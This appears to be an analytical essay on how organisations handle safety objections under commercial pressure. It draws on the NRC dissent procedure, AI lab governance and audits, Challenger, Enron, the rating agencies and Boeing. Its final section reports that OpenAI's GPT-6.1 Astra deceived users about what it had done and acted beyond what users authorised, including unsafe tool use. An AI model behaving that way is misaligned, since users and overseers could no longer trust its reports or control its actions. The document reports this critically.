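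*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier draft of the two researchers' paper. One standard deviation more use of internal reporting systems was associated with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 8.9 per cent less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The researchers found no sign that heavier use led to more reports to regulators, a common fear among managers.

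Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, although one might expect misconduct to increase both. They infer that most firms have problems and that the number of reports mainly reflects how well managers find out about them. The data fit this, but also fit another explanation. Firms that manipulated their earnings more, or had weaker governance, used their reporting systems less, so a well-run firm may both promote its hotline and avoid lawsuits for reasons unrelated to the hotline.

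Most of these reports concern matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, where a manager who learns the facts usually knows what to do. They have little in common with a dispute about a launch. A lab's executives may already know that testing is incomplete and have decided to launch anyway, in which case a hotline report gives them no new information. A hotline is more useful when the information has not reached them, for example because a product head has told the chief executive that the tests went well. A lab should not take a lack of hotline reports as evidence that its staff have no concerns.

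### How a nuclear regulator handles an objection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a formal procedure for employees to object when they think the agency has made a mistake. It calls such an objection a differing professional opinion. The agency's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the rules, which work roughly as follows.

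1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor. The agency expects this to settle most cases.
2. If that fails and the document in question is still a draft, the employee can use a separate "non-concurrence" process. Once the agency has settled its position, the employee files a differing professional opinion on a standard form.
3. The director of the Office of Enforcement and a programme manager assign the case to the head of the relevant office or region. Together with that person and the employee, they set up a panel of staff who know the subject.
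4. The panel sends its conclusions and recommendations to the office head, who makes the decision and gives the employee the reasons. The target for reaching a decision is 135 business days.
5. An employee who still disagrees can appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior manager, or to the commissioners themselves if the office reports directly to them. The target is another 77 business days.
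6. The office head assigns any follow-up work, sets dates for it and tells the employee about delays.

Employees can go to the inspector general or Congress whether or not they use the procedure, which is also open to contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it has one process for drafts and another for settled positions, so an employee who speaks up early has a chance to change the document before anyone has to defend it.

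Much of this procedure is worth copying at a lab. The objector helps choose the panel, gets written reasons and can appeal to someone above the decision-maker. The weak point is that the panel only advises, and the person who decides may run the office that made the original decision.

A nuclear plant's licence allowed its reactor to run for up to 10 days with one emergency diesel generator out of service. Repairing the damaged generator would take far longer, so the owner asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for 21 days and then for 62. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the NRC approved the requests and staff filed differing professional opinions. The dissent procedure let them nominate one member of the review panel and left the final decision to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation.

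The timing in that case would worry people at a lab. Under the 2023 targets, the agency has 27 weeks to answer an objection, or more than 42 including an appeal, while the owner wanted permission lasting less than nine weeks. Senior officials can act sooner if an objection seems to point to an immediate danger, and the 2023 rules added a rapid process, but someone has to decide that the case warrants faster treatment.

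Dissent procedures can also be slow in practice. In one case at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee disagreed with how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue. An office director set up a panel in November 2008 and issued a decision in late May 2009. The employee appealed in June, and the file reached the executive director in July (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2010). The agency deserves credit for letting outsiders reconstruct this timeline. No AI lab has published a comparable file on a disputed launch.

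The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed its dissent procedure repeatedly. Its inspector general audited an earlier version in *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. The NRC reports that it appointed a special panel in 2001 to judge whether the process worked. A later NRC project collected staff complaints and drafted changes to address the most common ones.

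In 2018 Renee Pedersen, a former manager of the programme, completed a study of reprisal, Utility Dive reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* cites its findings that only 68 per cent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and that 20 per cent had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. The same group's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* adds that only 15 per cent of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion.

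The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and chose the figures that supported its case. The 15 per cent may also include people who would resolve the matter with their supervisor, which the agency wants them to do. Still, almost a third of the agency's employees were not convinced that they were safe, even though it had rules against reprisal and had offered a formal dissent procedure for decades. Their fear had some basis, since the NRC Office of the Inspector General has listed retaliation for a differing professional opinion among the cases it handled.

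Former senior officials have a different complaint. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, summarised a workshop of former NRC officials, who thought the procedure was critical to the agency's safety culture but too slow and too expensive for minor disputes. They wanted the effort to match the importance of the issue, and ways to settle cases without escalating them. The participants' former posts included five as commissioner and four as executive director but only one as engineer, so they were mostly people who had received objections. The organisation that held the workshop also wants faster licensing. The participants still have a point, because managers will come to dread all objections if a trivial one takes as many months as a serious one.

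### What the labs have set up

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can delay a release. Most safety staff work under the chief executive, with the board as a second check. OpenAI also published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, which offers staff an anonymous hotline.

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave release decisions to the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the safety framework. Staff could report violations anonymously to that officer, and the policy called for a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. That route matters because staff would otherwise have to report the officer's misconduct to the officer. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect directors.

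Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, to review the company's response when a model approached a dangerous threshold. Meta's framework of the same year left the decision to senior leaders after a multidisciplinary review. xAI's framework assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers and said staff had whistleblower protection for warning government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That protection would do little for an employee with a less immediate concern, such as a test that ended too early.

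*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Whether a company encourages employees to speak up is just one of the 65 criteria, listed under risk culture, so the overall score is weak evidence of whether a tester at a given lab could safely object.

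The scores for governance come closer to the question of who can overrule whom:

| What the scoring looked for | Result across the 12 companies |
| --- | --- |
| Risk governance overall | Median of 20%; 75% for a company that matched the best peer on every criterion |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25%; the rest 0% |
| A role for internal audit | Seven companies at 0% |

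Governance had the widest gap between the median score and the score a company could reach by copying its peers. This reflects a little badly on the companies, because deciding who may stop a launch takes no scientific breakthrough, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks used phrases such as "as appropriate" about steps as drastic as pausing development. They also found that most did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, so a researcher who wants to appeal may not know who decides.

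The scoring covers written commitments rather than what people do, so a company with a low score may still have these arrangements. For example, a lab could have an excellent risk officer whom its framework never mentions. A lab could also promise a risk officer in its framework but not have an effective one, which would be harder to detect from outside.

### Auditors

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes filling one of these gaps with a team that checks the lab's risk management and reports directly to the board. He uses a three-line model common in banking. Product teams form the first line and are responsible for the risks they create. Risk specialists form the second, helping the product teams and challenging them. Internal auditors form the third, staying out of daily operations and telling the board whether the other two lines are working.

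Most safety staff belong in the second line of this model, since they both help to build the AI system and criticise it. An internal auditor would not need to repeat their tests. If a lab's framework required four weeks of biological testing and the lab allowed two because of a cloud provider's conference, the auditor could report that to the board without knowing any biology or claiming that the system was dangerous. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would give a tester someone to talk to who does not report to the product head.

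Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on having people who can spot bad practice. Capture seems the most likely of these to matter under commercial pressure, because auditors who hope to get a better job at the lab may not want to become known for spoiling its largest contract.

Outside reviewers avoid that temptation. Homewood and colleagues discuss possible reviewers, including large accounting firms, companies that evaluate AI models, and partnerships between the two. In the most modest design they describe, a lab would hire an accounting firm whenever it liked, show the firm only documents about how the lab intends to govern itself, announce that a review had happened, and delay nothing, whatever the firm found. In the most ambitious, reviewers would examine technical systems every year, and the lab would hold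 back certain actions until it complied in key areas.

Both kinds of compliance review would allow a lab to say that an independent party had reviewed it, but only the ambitious one would help a researcher trying to postpone a launch. Both would check whether a lab is following its framework, not whether the framework is good, so a lab could pass by weakening its promises first.

Labs have a legitimate reason to limit what reviewers see, because a stolen model could do more harm than a rushed test. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and using secure reading rooms, as other sensitive industries do.

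On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. How much difference these measures make will depend largely on whether auditors may interview testers alone and whether a lab has to wait for their findings before it launches.

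The list of companies also covers only some of the outside parties that could put commercial pressure on a lab. It includes Google and Nvidia, which are both investors in Anthropic, but not Microsoft or Amazon. An auditor at OpenAI could examine how the company responded to a request from Microsoft but would have no right under this agreement to ask Microsoft why it made the request.

### When the lab closes the team

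A lab can also end an argument with its safety staff by reorganising their teams. OpenAI closed three teams with safety or oversight roles in less than two years. The best known was the superalignment team, which it disbanded in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company.

Leike had already complained inside OpenAI that his team was not getting the computing power the company had promised, and he said so publicly when he left. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes him as writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

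Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They did not yet know when the company would reach its safety bar for releases, they wrote, and "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company. The reply was about launches, whereas Leike's complaint was largely about resources, and Axios reports no figures on resources from Altman or Brockman.

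In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Rosie Campbell, who later testified about the Indian test, had worked on the team. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team, which explained and promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation.

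No outside commercial party is known to have asked for any of these closures. Leike's account suggests that OpenAI itself preferred products, and there is no way to trace whether partners or customers encouraged that preference.

There is a decent case for spreading safety staff around a company. A researcher who works beside the engineers hears about problems earlier than one in a separate department, and product teams cannot dismiss safety as somebody else's job, which was the danger Pernell saw at banks. But the researchers then report to new managers, who may have launches to deliver, and they lose a leader who could ask for computing power on behalf of all of them. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, he could speak for a team backed by a public promise. Five researchers in five product groups would each have to ask a different manager for more time.

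To judge a reorganisation, it helps to know where the people and money went. If the researchers kept a common budget and someone senior who could object on their behalf, closing their team may have done little harm. Announcements rarely include these details.

### Procedures for show

A sceptic could reasonably say that these arrangements are all for show. A company sets up a committee to satisfy regulators and investors, fills it with agreeable people, and carries on as before. The compulsory risk officers are the best evidence for this view, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that even the risk committees financial firms set up voluntarily had a largely symbolic effect. The scoring of safety frameworks also supports it, since a promise to do what seems appropriate is almost impossible to break.

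I think the sceptic is right about procedures that nobody uses, but not about all procedures. In the 2012 study, banks with committees that met often did better than banks with committees that rarely met. Stubben and Welch found that heavier use of hotlines by employees went with fewer lawsuits. Neither result proves that the procedures caused the difference, but both suggest looking at how much procedures are used instead of at the organisation chart.

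A dissent procedure can cause managers trouble later, even if they set it up for show. Once a tester has filed a written objection, the lab can no longer claim that nobody warned it. That gives managers a reason to take the next objection more seriously, or to discourage people from writing objections down. Which they do probably depends on whether anyone outside the chain of command will ever read the objections.

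A lab that wanted to show its dissent procedure was real could give an auditor four numbers each year: how many objections staff raised, how many changed a decision, how long each took to resolve, and how many of the objectors still had comparable jobs two years later. It could do this without revealing anything about its models. Several years without a changed decision would be hard to explain, though a single such year would not prove bad faith, because the objections might have been weak.

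The lab would also have to decide what happens while an objection is pending. The researcher whose cloud provider wants a launch in two weeks gains little from a fair hearing that takes six months. OpenAI's rule from August 2026, which halts a flagged process by default, puts the burden on those who want to continue. A lab could treat launches the same way. A written objection from a qualified tester would automatically delay the launch for a short time, and someone outside the product team would have a few days to uphold or dismiss the objection. Some testers would object too often, and each delay would cost money. But a partner that knew about the rule in advance could allow for it when scheduling its conference.

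## What happened in other industries when a customer pressed?

In 1986 Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he would not recommend launching against the company's advice, much as a lab could treat a tester's objection as a reason to wait. But NASA was also Thiokol's customer, and after its managers attacked the advice, the company reversed it before midnight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, and all seven people on board died.

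Accountants, credit-rating analysts and aircraft engineers have faced similar commercial pressure. Their cases are better documented than most disputes at AI labs because investigators could demand documents and sworn testimony.

### The night before Challenger

The fullest account comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission. The shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. From December 1982, NASA classed the seals as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding damage to a back-up seal, it placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, waived the constraint six times in a row.

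On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They met for an hour and agreed that this was far outside their experience. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the site, asked for Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to be involved because he wanted the engineers, not the programme's managers, to make the decision.

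A first call with NASA began at 5.45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, took it as a recommendation to delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme one level up. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it raised only some questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

The main teleconference started at 8.45 pm, with some of the charts still handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, based his argument on the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the seals had been at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards he had found jet-black grease between the O-rings of both boosters, a sign that hot gas had got past the first seal. Cold rubber is stiffer, and Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The first seal would take longer to close, and by then the second might no longer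 work.

Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight was much worse. When NASA asked for numbers, he had none beyond those on the charts, although he and a colleague had been trying to get more test data since October. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53°F.

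The engineers could have made a stronger argument by including the undamaged flights. Among the damaged flights alone, a cold one and a warm one seem to cancel out. But only three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or warmer had shown heat damage, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. That figure overstates the evidence a little because the dividing line was chosen afterwards, but the comparison would have answered the point about the warm flight. The engineers had only one afternoon to prepare, which is a drawback of raising a concern the day before a launch.

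NASA's managers objected to the recommendation. Hardy said he was "appalled" by it but would not go against the contractor. Mulloy said the data did not change the case for flying. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that waiting for 53°F might mean waiting until April. He later doubted that anyone in Utah had heard the remark about April.

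At about 10.30 pm Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, began by saying they needed a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

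When the call resumed, Kilminster said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he'd had his say and that managers were entitled to decide. McDonald kept objecting in Florida, where NASA staff told him it was not his concern. Around 11.30 pm Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the seals. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, later told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

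Lund's explanation of why he changed his mind is probably the most useful part of the testimony for people who review releases. NASA had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. Lund said that the company instead ended up trying to prove that night that the motor would fail, and could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out during questioning that this was impossible to prove because most of the seals worked. A tester with half the results is in the same position if a partner asks for proof that a model will cause harm.

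The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views and "in order to accommodate a major customer". Some of those involved rejected that account of the motive. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and that the managers had discussed tests in which an O-ring still sealed with large pieces cut out of it. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. None of the testimony in the commission's chapter on the decision describes a threat to the company's contract. But Boisjoly recalled that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching at any point, and the main change between the two recommendations was that NASA had criticised the first.

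A second contractor, Rockwell, had built the shuttle itself and worried that morning that ice on the launch pad could damage it. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company thought it unsafe to fly. One of them told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a warning of a small extra risk, not a request to stop the launch. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for seeming to ask for proof that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but Petrone's firm objection became weaker as it passed through the people who had to deliver it to the customer.

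### Commercial pressure or routine?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying the decision to launch Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she rejected the story that NASA's managers knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to a schedule, and argued that the launch was a terrible mistake rather than misconduct.

Vaughan's central idea is the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own standards. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this happened with the seals. Engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan also emphasised that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to be secretive, and that people explained away unwelcome test results.

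The two accounts overlap more than this summary suggests. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan counted production pressure among the things that make deviance normal. The accounts differ mainly on what the managers were thinking.

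Vaughan's account explains NASA's side of the call well. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those about many earlier flights, and Mulloy still maintained after the accident that the matter had not needed to go higher. People who knew they were risking seven lives would probably not have talked like that. The account explains Thiokol's side less well. Lund backed his engineers earlier in the evening but had stopped by 11 pm, with no new flight data. The simplest explanation is that Thiokol depended on NASA as a customer, though Lund may not have feared losing the contract. He said Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. A customer with its own expertise can make a supplier doubt a correct judgement without threatening anything.

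These explanations lead to different remedies at a lab. If the danger is a customer's displeasure, keeping the customer away from the testers helps. That would not have been enough at NASA, where managers had already waived the same constraint six times. Rosie Campbell's worry about the precedent set by the India test fits the second explanation, since a partner that has skipped one review without consequences may not see skipping the next as an exception.

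### Why NASA created a technical authority

In February 2003 another shuttle, Columbia, broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights too, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing. The pressure came from NASA's own schedule, not from a customer.

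The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would set technical requirements and decide on every waiver. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's current technical authority system grew out of that recommendation.

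Such an authority, rather than Mulloy, would have decided whether to grant the six waivers. It might also have given Thiokol's engineers someone to talk to at NASA who was not trying to meet a launch date. It could not have stopped Thiokol's managers from overruling the engineers, because those managers worked for a different organization. An AI lab that creates a similar authority protects its testers from its own product managers. To deal with an impatient cloud provider, the lab would also want the provider to have a safety officer whom the testers could call.

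### The client that asked for a different expert

Arthur Andersen both audited and advised the energy company Enron. A 2002 U.S. Senate inquiry found that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from doing much of this consulting for companies they audit.

Carl Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*, Bass raised concerns about Enron's accounting for about two years. In 1999 he lost his place on the audit of an Enron subsidiary because, he later testified, the company found him "too rule-oriented". In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster, but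 the auditors allowed it.

The worst dispute concerned four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. They were backed largely by Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. By early 2001 two of them were in trouble. Enron wanted to count all four together so that the healthy two would cover the others and it could avoid reporting a loss of about $300 million. Bass and a colleague concluded that the accounting rules did not allow this. Fox News reported testimony that David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, and his team disregarded the advice. The team then approved another method, which Bass also opposed.

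Enron complained that Carl Bass was too "cynical" about its transactions. "Client sees need to replace Carl", an Andersen executive wrote in a note that a congressional committee later released, according to Fox News. In March 2001 the Professional Standards Group took Bass off Enron matters. Bass testified that Duncan said he had appealed to Enron on Bass's behalf, but that Enron's chief accounting officer, Rick Causey, would not change his position.

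Even if Duncan did appeal, his support meant little. He ran the account that brought in the $52 million, and his team had already gone against Bass's advice. He was also asking the client's permission for something Andersen could have decided for itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Lawyer Alleges Witness Intimidation* reports that prosecutors at Andersen's later trial used testimony from Bass and another specialist to show a wider conflict between the firm's technical experts and the partners serving Enron.

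Bass had never complained to Enron about the Raptors and could not understand how the company knew that anyone had consulted him. Presumably somebody at Andersen had told Enron. The audit team also wrote memos that falsely recorded his support for parts of the arrangement, and corrected them only in the autumn, when Enron was already in trouble. An AI lab could prevent both problems fairly easily by keeping testers' names out of anything it sends to a partner and letting testers check how a release file describes their opinion before anyone relies on it.

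Enron's directors told the U.S. Senate inquiry that they had not known of Bass's removal. They had regularly given Andersen the chance to speak to them without Enron's managers present, and Andersen had never passed on its concerns. But none of the audit committee members whom the inquiry interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's long-serving chairman, told a senator that no auditor had ever told him it was too close to management, and that "they would not last very long if they did that."

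Andersen reviewed the Raptors again that autumn and concluded that Bass had been right. Enron closed them, took a $710 million charge and went bankrupt in December 2001. CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron* reports that Texas later revoked Bass's accounting licence over earlier Enron audits, from 1997 and 1998, although administrative judges had recommended only a fine and an admonishment. JD Supra reports that a state appeals court later found that the regulator had followed proper procedures. That case was separate from the Raptors, and Bass could be right about them even if he had missed a problem in the earlier audits.

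### Analysts whom banks could complain about

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned mortgages into securities and needed high credit ratings to sell them. The banks chose and paid the rating agency, and could go to a competitor if they disliked its rating. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) listed the drive for market share and pressure from investment banks among the reasons Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave inaccurate ratings. The Center for Public Integrity reports that internal documents described the agencies as "beholden" to the banks. According to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*, the Senate report also found that analysts faced threats of dismissal if they lost lucrative business.

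Some of the most specific evidence came from former Moody's staff. Mark Froeba told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that bankers could single out the analysts who gave them the most trouble, and learned that Moody's would cooperate when they complained. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* also reports that he alleged top managers fired independent-minded analysts. Richard Michalek, who had reviewed the legal structure of complex deals, told the Senate about a "just say yes" culture, according to Courthouse News.

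Froeba's account resembles what happened to Bass, except that Moody's seems to have made a habit of cooperating. Analysts who noticed this would have had a reason to go easy on a bank before it complained. What happened to individuals is less clear. Michalek (2010) said in *Statement of Richard Michalek* that Moody's eliminated his position in December 2007, but the market for these securities had collapsed by then, so the date is poor evidence of retaliation. Kolchinsky (2010) described a more direct case in *Statement of Eric Kolchinsky*. He had run the Moody's business that rated securities backed by subprime mortgages, and he said the company suspended him after he warned its compliance staff of what he believed was a breach of securities law.

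Pressure only partly explains the wrong ratings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also blamed faulty models, too few staff, and federal rules that encouraged everyone to seek top ratings. An analyst who resisted the pressure but used a bad model would still have got many ratings wrong. Some of the pressure also came from the agencies' own managers, who wanted market share for its own sake and used the banks' complaints to get it.

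### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify on its behalf that aircraft meet its rules. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to judge its products as the FAA would, so of these groups they most resemble safety staff at an AI lab.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceptions, not how often employees approved something they should have refused.

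This pressure was internal, but a customer had given Boeing one reason to apply some of it. The same committee found that Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX for Southwest Airlines by $1 million if the FAA required pilots to train on a simulator. The contract made an unwelcome safety finding expensive, which gave Boeing's managers a reason to pressure engineers without Southwest having to contact them. A lab that promises a partner a discount for late delivery would give its own managers a similar reason to pressure testers.

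Congress then ordered an expert review, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of its certification staff, which made interference harder, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. Changing who signs an employee's appraisal therefore gives only partial protection if someone else still influences their pay.

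### How close are these cases to an AI lab?

| Case | Who could remove the objector | Did a senior manager stand by them? | Did an independent body hear them in time? | Match with a lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger | Thiokol, their employer | Lund did, then changed his mind | No | Close on dependence, but NASA wanted Thiokol's agreement |
| Andersen | Andersen, at Enron's request | Duncan said he appealed, without success | No; Enron's board did not know | Close for in-house reviewers whom a commercial team can ignore |
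| Rating agencies | The agency, after banks complained | Little sign of it | No; inquiries came after the crisis | Fair; clients could also go to a competitor |
| Boeing | Boeing, through pay and layoffs | Not known in most cases | The FAA could, if staff felt able to report | Closest on the job itself, but the pressure was internal |

In all four industries, the employer held the power to punish staff, even when the customer wanted someone removed. This helps a lab in one respect, because it can protect its staff without a partner's consent. It can refuse to discuss individual testers with a partner. Andersen could have done this, but it would have risked losing a million dollars a week.

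Lund and Duncan both show that a sympathetic manager may be of little help when he also has to keep the customer happy. McDonald was more stubborn, but he was in Florida while the decision was being made in Utah. None of them could take the objection to someone who had authority over the launch or the accounts and no stake in the customer relationship.

The largest difference between Challenger and the AI cases is whether the customer can act alone. Hardy would not recommend a launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol's managers could probably have stopped the launch by repeating the advice they had given an hour earlier. A lab has that kind of power only if its contract and its control over the model provide it, and OpenAI lacked it in practice when Microsoft ran the India test. Where a partner does need the lab's approval, though, Challenger suggests that frightened managers underestimate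 how much power this gives them.

Objectors at an AI lab, and the managers who overrule them, may also wait much longer to learn who was right. Boisjoly's fear came true in public within a day, and Enron's accounting problems came to light within months of Bass's removal. If a model helped someone plan an attack two years after its release, investigators might never connect the attack with a test that a partner's deadline had cut short.

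All of these cases also come from disasters, which makes them a poor guide to how often suppliers give in. Suppose customers press for a dangerous decision 100 times, suppliers refuse 80 times, and two of the other 20 decisions end in catastrophe. Investigators will study those two, and a reader of their reports will conclude that suppliers always give in. The cases also leave out objections that turned out to be mistaken, where the customer was right to push back.

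Successful caution leaves very little record. On 27 January 1986, a few hours before the argument about the seals, NASA called off that day's launch because of high crosswinds. The commission wrote a couple of sentences about that decision and a whole chapter about the decision to launch the next morning.

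## When have objections inside AI labs changed a decision?

Safety staff at OpenAI had about a week in the spring of 2024 to run a new set of tests on its GPT-4o model. The company's leaders had already chosen a launch date in May. Two months after the launch, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to finish them, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

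OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had also said that more than 70 outside experts had looked for weaknesses in GPT-4o before release, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). The outside experts' work doesn't answer the complaint, which was about the company's own tests for catastrophic risks.

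The Wall Street Journal later gave a harsher account, reporting that staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and could not double-check their results. Its sources said that an analysis after the launch found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. But the rule at the time, quoted by DailyAI, let the company release a model with a risk rating of up to "Medium", and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o put persuasion only just inside that band. On OpenAI's own scoring, more time would probably have led to the same launch, but I would call that luck because the staff had no chance to check the answer beforehand.

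The Journal's sources also said that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began a day later. Google was a rival, and there is no evidence that a cloud provider, investor, customer or partner asked for the date, so the pressure came from OpenAI's own leaders. The staff who complained were in a weak position because they had no failed test to cite and could say only that they needed more time.

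### GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal objections changed a decision at OpenAI in September 2026. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the release because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards in internal tests (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, The Irish Times, 2026).

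The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (News, 2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that the model would go ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's reasons. The new model had improved on "laziness", or giving up too early, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what the user had authorised or on reporting its own work. Jain described this as a trade-off. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle finishes more tasks, but some obstacles exist for good reason. Someone on the product side could therefore have reasonably argued that GPT-6.1 Astra was the better product.

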